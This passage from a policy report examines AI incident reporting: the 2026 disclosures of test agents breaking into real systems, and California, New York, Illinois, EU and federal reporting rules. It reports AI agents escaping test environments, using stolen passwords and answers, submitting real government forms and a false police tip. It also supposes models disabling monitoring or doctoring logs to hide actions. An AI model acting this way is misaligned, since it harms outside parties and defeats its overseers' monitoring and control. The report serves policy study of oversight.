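Accascina supports SAFE but thinks the draft leaves out two things that made ASRS work, one of which is a trusted public recipient for reports. He reported his mistake because the report went to NASA, a public institution that could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome. The SAFE draft has no equivalent of NASA and gives no role to any international public institution.

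He wants public bodies to help decide what counts as an incident and to help spread the lessons, but he does not want governments to run SAFE or read its confidential reports. One of his candidates is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which already monitors AI incidents. He wants the public bodies' role settled before SAFE's trial phase, because the first members' categories and habits will be hard to change later. His example is the internet address system, which the United States began moving to private-sector leadership in 1998. By his account, the system did not gain international legitimacy until 2016.

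He is also concerned about who gets to learn from the reports. Under the draft, SAFE may publish some findings, subject to safety considerations. Accascina asks whose safety that means, since a company could describe its embarrassment as a security risk. In his CircleID essay he proposes that reports stay confidential by default and lessons become public by default. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not have the final say on publication.

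The argument for public lessons is strong, because developers outside the alliance can make the same mistakes. An agent that a small company builds from a freely available model can pick up a stray password just as easily as a member's agent can. If only members learn how the freight company's records disappeared, a customer of another developer may lose records the same way. ASRS avoids this problem by publishing its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, for anyone to read, and it typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

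Some lessons from AI incidents would also help attackers, which is less of a problem in aviation. A warning about a confusing chart can go out at once, but a description of how an agent broke out of a test environment may need to wait until other developers have closed the same gap. Accascina's time-limited exceptions would allow this delay.

### Radar and the view from outside

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on the essay, raised an objection that applies to any voluntary system for AI companies. Pilots file reports partly because doing so earns them limited immunity, and Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same protection after the summer's incidents. Air traffic controllers can also see a plane in the wrong place without a report from the pilot, while an outside body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence can't observe incidents independently.

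The FAA's waiver is valuable only to a pilot who might get caught. If nobody could have seen Accascina's plane, he would have had no penalty to fear and so no use for the strip. In the earlier example with invented figures, the developer with a 20% chance of discovery stayed silent even with legal protection. The FAA's terms would therefore do less to encourage reporting by AI companies than by pilots, unless someone also made the companies' incidents easier to detect.

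Still, people report many problems to ASRS that radar cannot show. Flight attendants filed 1,302 reports in February 2026, and no controller can see what goes wrong in a cabin. Some of them presumably report because it is little trouble and might help. An AI company's employees may feel the same way, but under SAFE the company would make the report, and its lawyers would probably read it first.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that agents had breached, as well as from developers. Outsiders are best able to detect an incident when an agent reaches someone else's system. They would usually miss an agent that tried a stolen password inside its own developer's network and failed.

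Accascina called the objection "a very good point" and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. That would help companies that already want to share information describe and compare incidents in the same terms, but it would give companies that prefer silence no reason to disclose. Boitano's flight recorder has the same weakness. After a plane crash, federal investigators can take the recorder without the airline's consent, but under SAFE the developer would keep the logs, and often only the developer would know that they contained anything to investigate.

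## What happened when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real computer systems during testing. In October, Anthropic disclosed a set of smaller incidents, including a false tip to the police. The companies had no special legal protection for these disclosures, so their experience gives some idea of what developers risk by disclosing without it. They also had little legal duty to disclose. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the break-ins clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident.

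### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems in July. It shut the intruder out, told law enforcement and announced the breach on July 16, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not which model was behind it (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

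The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, and on July 20 staff connected the activity to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI had missed warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These were near misses, since nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed, and OpenAI disclosed them only after the breach.

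OpenAI's July 21 announcement was short. Within days, executives at other AI companies were pressing for details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions because the investigation was ongoing (Fortune (2026)). In updates to the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was contacting the owners of other services its models had used, and that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behavior. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical report and the two groups published their own findings.

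### Anthropic searches its own records

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By July 24, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

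The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search was quick but missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR to examine. Those transcripts showed a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

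The September report also corrected Anthropic's July explanation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless. Anthropic attributed its earlier mistake partly to its desire to disclose quickly.

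That kind of correction is useful to other developers, but a plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury the July explanation next to the September one and suggest that the company had played down its fault.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another incident. It reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test. This happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published the assessment on October 23, eleven weeks after AISI's report.

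### Slower disclosures

By late August, Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. Google took longer to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months and acknowledged the incident only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

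OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a portal for Medicare statistics. It waited a month after discovering the breach, then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

Anthropic regretted saying too much before it understood the facts. OpenAI waited until it understood them and regretted the delay. A developer could avoid both mistakes by immediately telling the affected party what happened and explaining why in a later report.

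### Visa applications and a false murder tip

In October, Anthropic reported several incidents that did not involve the kind of hacking seen in July. One of its models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. A State Department official told Axios that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

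Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

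Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and notified the State Department on October 8. It also briefed the White House. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which called the real-world impact minimal. The report left out the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

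The police criticized the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. The dates show how much of each delay came before the developer knew about the incident:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer contacted those affected | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 21 | July 21 |
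| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False murder tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 |

In every case, the developer took longer to identify the incident than to disclose it. Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the false tip and then one or two weeks to tell the police. Legal protection for disclosure could have directly shortened only the second delay. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first.

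Legal protection might still indirectly affect whether developers find incidents. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to search its old records, because it can't disclose an incident it never found or be blamed for hiding it. Anthropic searched anyway, but other developers' lawyers may advise against searching.

### What others learned

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and within days this exposed failures at Anthropic too. Anthropic also urged other developers to review their tests. Lessons from hospitals' national database of patient safety reports spread far more slowly.

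Anthropic also built new tests from its own incidents and from those that other companies had disclosed. In a re-creation of one intrusion, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that the re-creation was a simulation, so the models might behave differently on the real internet.

OpenAI now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

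On October 16, a week after Anthropic's report, three federal agencies published voluntary practices, which Hoefer describes. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also create channels for reporting near misses. Agencies rarely write such guidance in a week, so they had probably started before Anthropic's report, and the earlier incidents may have influenced them.

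The disclosures did not prevent every repeat. Anthropic's model submitted 19 of its 20 visa applications in August, after the company had reported the July findings. The first review had focused on cybersecurity tests, and the visa form was part of a different kind of test.

### Investigations, demands and a lawsuit

Some of the scrutiny that followed was a response to the disclosures. In the week of August 24, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The subpoena came before OpenAI's full technical report, so the extra detail in that report can't have prompted it. But without the July announcement, Alabama might not have known that OpenAI was involved.

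OpenAI also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most powerful AI models. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

Representative Greg Casar led a congressional letter to Anthropic on August 10 about the July incidents and found the company's answers inadequate. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs and that the earliest of those incidents had gone undetected for about three months. He also asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's.

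The White House responded to Anthropic's October report the day it was published. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI, said that Anthropic's disclosure showed why the force was needed. Its leaders demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders did not specify the penalties for companies that failed to comply.

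The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies' reports. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss new laws or rules. Companies were thus told to disclose incidents immediately, without a clear penalty for failing to report or any promise of protection if they did.

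It is less certain whether the disclosures led to the investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The investigation began in the summer, so Anthropic's October report can't have prompted it. The July disclosures might have, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

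The connection to disclosure is weakest for a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The suit cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, an argument that didn't depend on the summer's disclosures. The nonprofits also sued Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, so companies that said less about incidents were sued too.

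### Whether candor drew the scrutiny

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) predicted that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Much of what followed fits that prediction. Alabama and the EU investigated OpenAI, while Casar and the White House criticized Anthropic. The FTC subpoenaed both companies, which had published the most about their failures.

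But OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had the most to explain. OpenAI's models carried out a major intrusion that lasted days, and Anthropic disclosed several incidents over three months. Investigators might have treated Google the same way if its model had done the same things. The 2026 cases differ too much to separate the effect of candor from the effect of the incident itself. That would require two similar incidents, one disclosed promptly and one that came out some other way.

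In the August Substack essay *The Courtesy Regime*, harmoniousdiscourse wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had received bad publicity for admitting their failures, while an unnamed lab whose models had misbehaved in a UK government test had received none. The unnamed lab was probably Anthropic. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic was publicly discussing what Claude Mythos 5 had done in UK government testing. If Anthropic was the unnamed lab, anonymity protected it for a few weeks at most.

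Most of the critics also wanted companies to be more forthcoming. The Philadelphia police objected to the delay, Casar complained of unanswered questions, and the EU's AI Office considered a report inadequate. Their complaints give companies a reason to disclose sooner and in more detail, though OpenAI received a subpoena despite its quick announcement in July.

Even if candid disclosure did attract scrutiny, legal protection would have prevented only part of it. Enforcement relief from the FTC could have reduced the risk of a federal penalty, but it would not have bound Alabama or the EU. A rule excluding OpenAI's report from evidence would have kept it out of court, but investigators could still have asked for the underlying logs. No legal protection would have prevented a congressional letter or a critical news story.

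Developers may also have faced a fairly small risk of being sued over these incidents. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself. Most of the reported attacks also exposed no personal data. If a developer's agent destroyed a freight company's shipping records, the company could show a clearer loss, and the developer would have more reason to want legal protection.

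That risk could grow as reports become more detailed. The federal guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, identify root causes and write incident reports. Like McGregor, Hoefer worries that such reports would help plaintiffs, and adds that they could also help prosecutors.

### Whether companies expected discovery anyway

The opposite view is that the companies needed no protection because they mostly disclosed what would have come out anyway. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this. It announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, but by then Hugging Face had already gone public and called in law enforcement. In Australia, where nobody had announced a breach, OpenAI waited a month. Google spoke when a newspaper already had the story. This pattern fits the earlier model, in which a high chance of discovery makes concealment less attractive.

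Anthropic's July report fits this explanation poorly. The two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which was already three months old. Employees or the outside firm that built the tests might have revealed a concealment. Still, Anthropic searched for incidents that few people could have found and then reported them within a week. The false tip is a similar case, because a spam filter had already caught it and the police did not know that an AI had written it.

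A company may also benefit from disclosure. harmoniousdiscourse discusses the suspicion that OpenAI's announcement also served as an advertisement, because a model that can break into a well-defended company must be very capable. That motive explains Anthropic's disclosures less well. Its models had entered systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and submitting unwanted visa applications would be unlikely to impress customers. Anthropic could still benefit from a reputation for honesty, because it markets itself on safety.

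In 2026, some developers disclosed serious incidents without legal protection, even when the victims hadn't noticed. We can't tell from the record how often developers disclose, because it leaves out the incidents that companies concealed. As the essay points out, an outsider can't distinguish a lab that has had no incidents from one that has kept them quiet.

Near misses inside a company are the least well documented. OpenAI's early warning signs became public only because a breach followed. Anthropic's October report included some events with little outside impact, but Casar had asked more broadly how many times in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorized container, and whether the company had told anyone. According to Casar, Anthropic did not answer.

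## Reporting duties and protections in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Developers mostly disclosed the 2026 incidents by choice, because the laws that require AI incident reports cover very few incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports. The state laws keep reports out of public records but don't prevent their use in lawsuits.

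The United States has no general federal duty to disclose AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Deleting a freight company's shipping records might trigger neither rule.

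### Who must report, and how fast

The three state laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the AI Act describes as having "systemic risk".

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum fine for not reporting |
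|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
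| EU, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and major infrastructure failures | National regulators or the EU's AI Office | Set by each member state |
| EU, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the online law library Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give them 72 hours, but that period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't extend the 72-hour deadline by delaying its conclusion that an incident occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death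 or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, 2026. If the breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it in California. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they would have required a report by July 23 at the latest.

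These deadlines don't make developers find incidents sooner. Anthropic discovered its January intrusion in August, so even a 72-hour deadline would have started about seven months after the intrusion.

New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the Illinois duties don't begin until 2028, but the section on incident reports doesn't specify a delayed start.

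*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems has applied since August 2, 2026, even though the EU has postponed the main safety requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For the most powerful models, a voluntary code of practice details the reporting duties. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

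The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to generate logs, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attack that builds slowly may go unnoticed for longer than that. Anthropic could not have found its January intrusion in August if it had kept its records for only six months.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws define a *critical safety incident* identically. An event qualifies if it is any one of these:

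1. **Misuse of model weights that hurts someone.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Someone must gain access to the weights, alter them or steal them, and a death or bodily injury must result.
2. **A catastrophe.** The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also have done so in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.
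3. **Loss of control that hurts someone.** The developer loses control of the model, causing a death or bodily injury.
4. **Dangerous deception.** The model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three kinds all require actual harm, and the thresholds are high. A developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt. It also wouldn't have to report a cyberattack by its model that destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer. Arnold and Llerena object that the government would learn little new from a law limited to mass harm.

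Dangerous deception is the only category of reportable incident that can include a near miss, and it has several conditions. Suppose the agent that deleted the shipping records had also edited its own log to hide the deletion. It would have deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, and done so outside a test for that behavior. But the developer could argue that a doctored log in a freight dispute is weak evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. The developer is also the first to judge that argument, and if it decides in its own favor, the state may never learn of the incident.

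### Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified

The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, so it could qualify only as dangerous deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered whether it met the conditions. OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers to complete a test, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But they might simply have used every available means to solve the problem, and it was not yet clear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about testing was easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

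Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most other improvements, and the breach fell far short of causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

But a regulator could reasonably argue that a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's systems has demonstrated an increased risk of something worse, even if the first victim suffered little harm. The laws list unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from human control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents had done both.

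California officials disagreed, saying that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording supports their reading at least as well as the opposite one, which suggests that the problem lies in the definition. The legislature may also have had a different sort of incident in mind. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

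Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that, under the definition, a developer owes the state a report only once it knows that its model was deceptive and that the deception signals catastrophic risk. Often nobody can know this without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They would require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected capabilities and security failures, and would let an agency adjust the list of what must be reported over time.

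GovAI recommends adding near misses, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws cover internal use in principle, since their reporting forms include a question about it, but most internal incidents will not fit any of the four kinds. GovAI also criticizes the EU's rules, under which OpenAI notified the authorities of the breach. Those rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

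### The five protections, law by law

| Protection | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence exclusion | None | None | None | None |
| Privilege | None | None | None | None |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Authorities must protect confidential business information |
| Enforcement relief | None | None | None | Self-reporting can count in a company's favor when authorities set some fines |
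| Liability immunity | None | None | None | None |

Confidentiality is the only protection that all four jurisdictions offer. In California, incident reports are "exempt from the California Public Records Act", and New York and Illinois have equivalent clauses. A company harmed in an incident can still demand the developer's copy of the report in a lawsuit, because the state reporting sections do not address discovery, evidence or privilege. Congress gave more protection to cyberattack reports in a 2022 law, which keeps them out of both discovery and court.

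The New York and Illinois laws expressly "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Both laws also include a clause specifying that they create no private right of action, but this doesn't give the developer immunity. The clause stops a freight company from suing because the developer reported late, but not from suing over the deletion.

New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the governor had tried to "dampen the sting of liability" for companies that report. The clause offers less protection than it seems to, because a developer could normally make that argument in court anyway, and the clause does not keep the developer's report from the jury.

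State agencies can also share confidential reports with other government bodies. California may send a report to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after it has "strongly" considered any risk to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly and is the only official who can sue for the fines. Pilots, by contrast, send their reports to NASA because it cannot punish them. None of the state reporting sections prohibits an agency from using a report against the company that wrote it.

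Prompt reporting does not reduce fines for other violations, either. New York and Illinois base the fine on the "severity of the violation". A developer that reports on time avoids the fine for failing to report, but its report may reveal a different violation. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to do so. If a framework promises that staff will review every severe alert within an hour, an honest report that nobody looked at one for three days would give the attorney general evidence of a violation.

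New York and Illinois give some leeway to developers that report before they are sure of the facts. Both states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. California, New York and Illinois all let developers amend their reports. Under these rules, an honest early mistake like the one in Anthropic's July explanation should not lead to a fine.

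### What a duty to report changes

The fines alone would rarely make concealing an incident more expensive, on average, than disclosing it. In the earlier invented example, disclosure costs the developer $9 million on average, while concealment costs $20 million if it is discovered. At a 20% chance of discovery, concealment costs $4 million on average. If state law covered the deletion, a $1 million fine would raise that average to only $4.2 million.

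| Fine for not reporting | Expected cost of concealing, at a 20% chance of discovery | Choice without protection (disclosure costs $9m) | Choice with protection (disclosure costs $6m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | Conceal | Conceal |
| $1m | $4.2m | Conceal | Conceal |
| $15m | $7m | Conceal | Disclose |
| $30m | $10m | Disclose | Disclose |

The EU's fines are much larger. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, which would make concealing an incident far too expensive even with a 20% chance of discovery.

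Most large companies don't weigh the odds of getting caught when the law requires them to report. Their lawyers tell them to comply, and an employee who knows the company withheld a report can go to the authorities. When an incident clearly qualifies, a developer will probably report it whether or not the law protects the report. In those cases, protection mainly affects what the developer includes in the report.

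The state laws require very little in a report, only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Suppose a model under internal testing disables part of its monitoring, hides this for a week, and during that week copies hacking tools to an outside server. The developer could write that the model "circumvented monitoring controls on March 3" and that staff have since fixed the problem. A more useful report would explain how the model found the gap and disclose that an engineer had warned about it in February and that other companies use the same monitoring tool. But the engineer's warning would also help a plaintiff most, so without protection from discovery, the developer has good reason to send the shorter version.

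Even a short report of dangerous deception must explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer has to state in writing that its model deceived it in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A rule excluding the report from evidence would make that admission easier to write. It might also affect whether the developer files at all, even though reporting is mandatory, because in a borderline case the company can avoid the admission by deciding that the incident doesn't qualify.

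The states have few ways to check those decisions. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. LawAI adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior after a report. Hospitals have faced mandatory reporting rules for much longer and still do not follow them consistently.

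### Reports so far, and plans to widen the duty

Outsiders do not yet know how many reports California has received. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymized, combined information. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. On November 10, 2026, New York opened its portal for large developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

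These summaries may not teach other developers much. Because the definition is so narrow, a state might receive only one or two reports a year, and a summary detailed enough to be useful could reveal whose model was involved. New York's office can write rules that require more information, including what developers must provide after an incident, but fuller reports would also give plaintiffs more material to request.

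In their November 2026 Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later. They say California's early choices, such as how officials sort and prioritize incident information, will shape its approach for years, and that the state needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. By that standard, the law's definition of an incident is a serious weakness, because it excludes the best-documented AI incident of 2026.

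Several parties have pushed for a broader law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18, the governor released recommendations that include more incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

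A wider reporting duty would cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach and perhaps the freight company's deleted records. Such incidents often have an identifiable victim with a reason to sue, so developers would have more to fear from a detailed report than under present law.

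## Federal proposals to protect AI incident reports in the United States

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require reports of many incidents that state law does not cover. It would prevent those reports from being used in court but leave developers liable for any harm the incidents caused.

The text on Moran's website, dated June 23, 2026, leaves the bill number and the committee blank. Congress has not enacted the bill. Unless it does so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control by then.

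The White House has its own framework for the most powerful models but has not published it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

### What developers would have to report

Moran's bill applies only to models and developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates as possible sources of significant risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for choosing them. Suppose the agent that deleted the freight company's shipping records runs on a designated model.

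The developer would have to send the Commerce Department a detailed report within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable incident has happened. It could file before it had all the facts, as long as it sent updates later. The Secretary would set a shorter deadline for incidents with an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

The bill lists these reportable events:

- a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to a system;
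- someone steals a model's weights, or tries to with a credible chance of success, or the model tries to copy them out itself;
- a model turns out to be able to give substantial help with dangerous cyberattacks;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research, and the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- a model turns out to be able to give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
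- one of these events nearly causes serious harm, and only luck or an outsider prevents it;
- anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation.

None of these items requires a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The freight deletion would qualify under the first item because the agent entered a database without authorization. That item also covers a model that is "attempting" to gain access, so the developer would have to report the incident even if the freight company's database had rejected the password.

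That first item covers more near misses than the clause written for them. The near-miss clause applies only if the harm was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided for reasons unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as the user lacking the skill to carry out a plan. If the developer's monitoring software had stopped the same plan at the last moment, the clause would not apply, although other developers might want to know how close the plan came to succeeding.

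The bill might have changed what the government knew in the summer of 2026. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company made this public only after the Hugging Face breach in July. If the bill had been in force and the model designated, OpenAI would probably have had to report this to the Commerce Department in early June. The company could have cited an exception for behavior in tests, but it is narrow. It applies only if the test was designed to elicit the behavior and was its only cause, the model is not in production, and the behavior does not suggest that the model would act similarly once released.

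A reporting duty this broad could also produce too many reports. In the UK government's test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. If agents do this often, a large developer might have something to report every day, and the bill provides no money for analysts to read the reports. The bill directs the Secretary to describe the reportable categories clearly and to minimize undue burden, so the number of reports would depend largely on the regulations.

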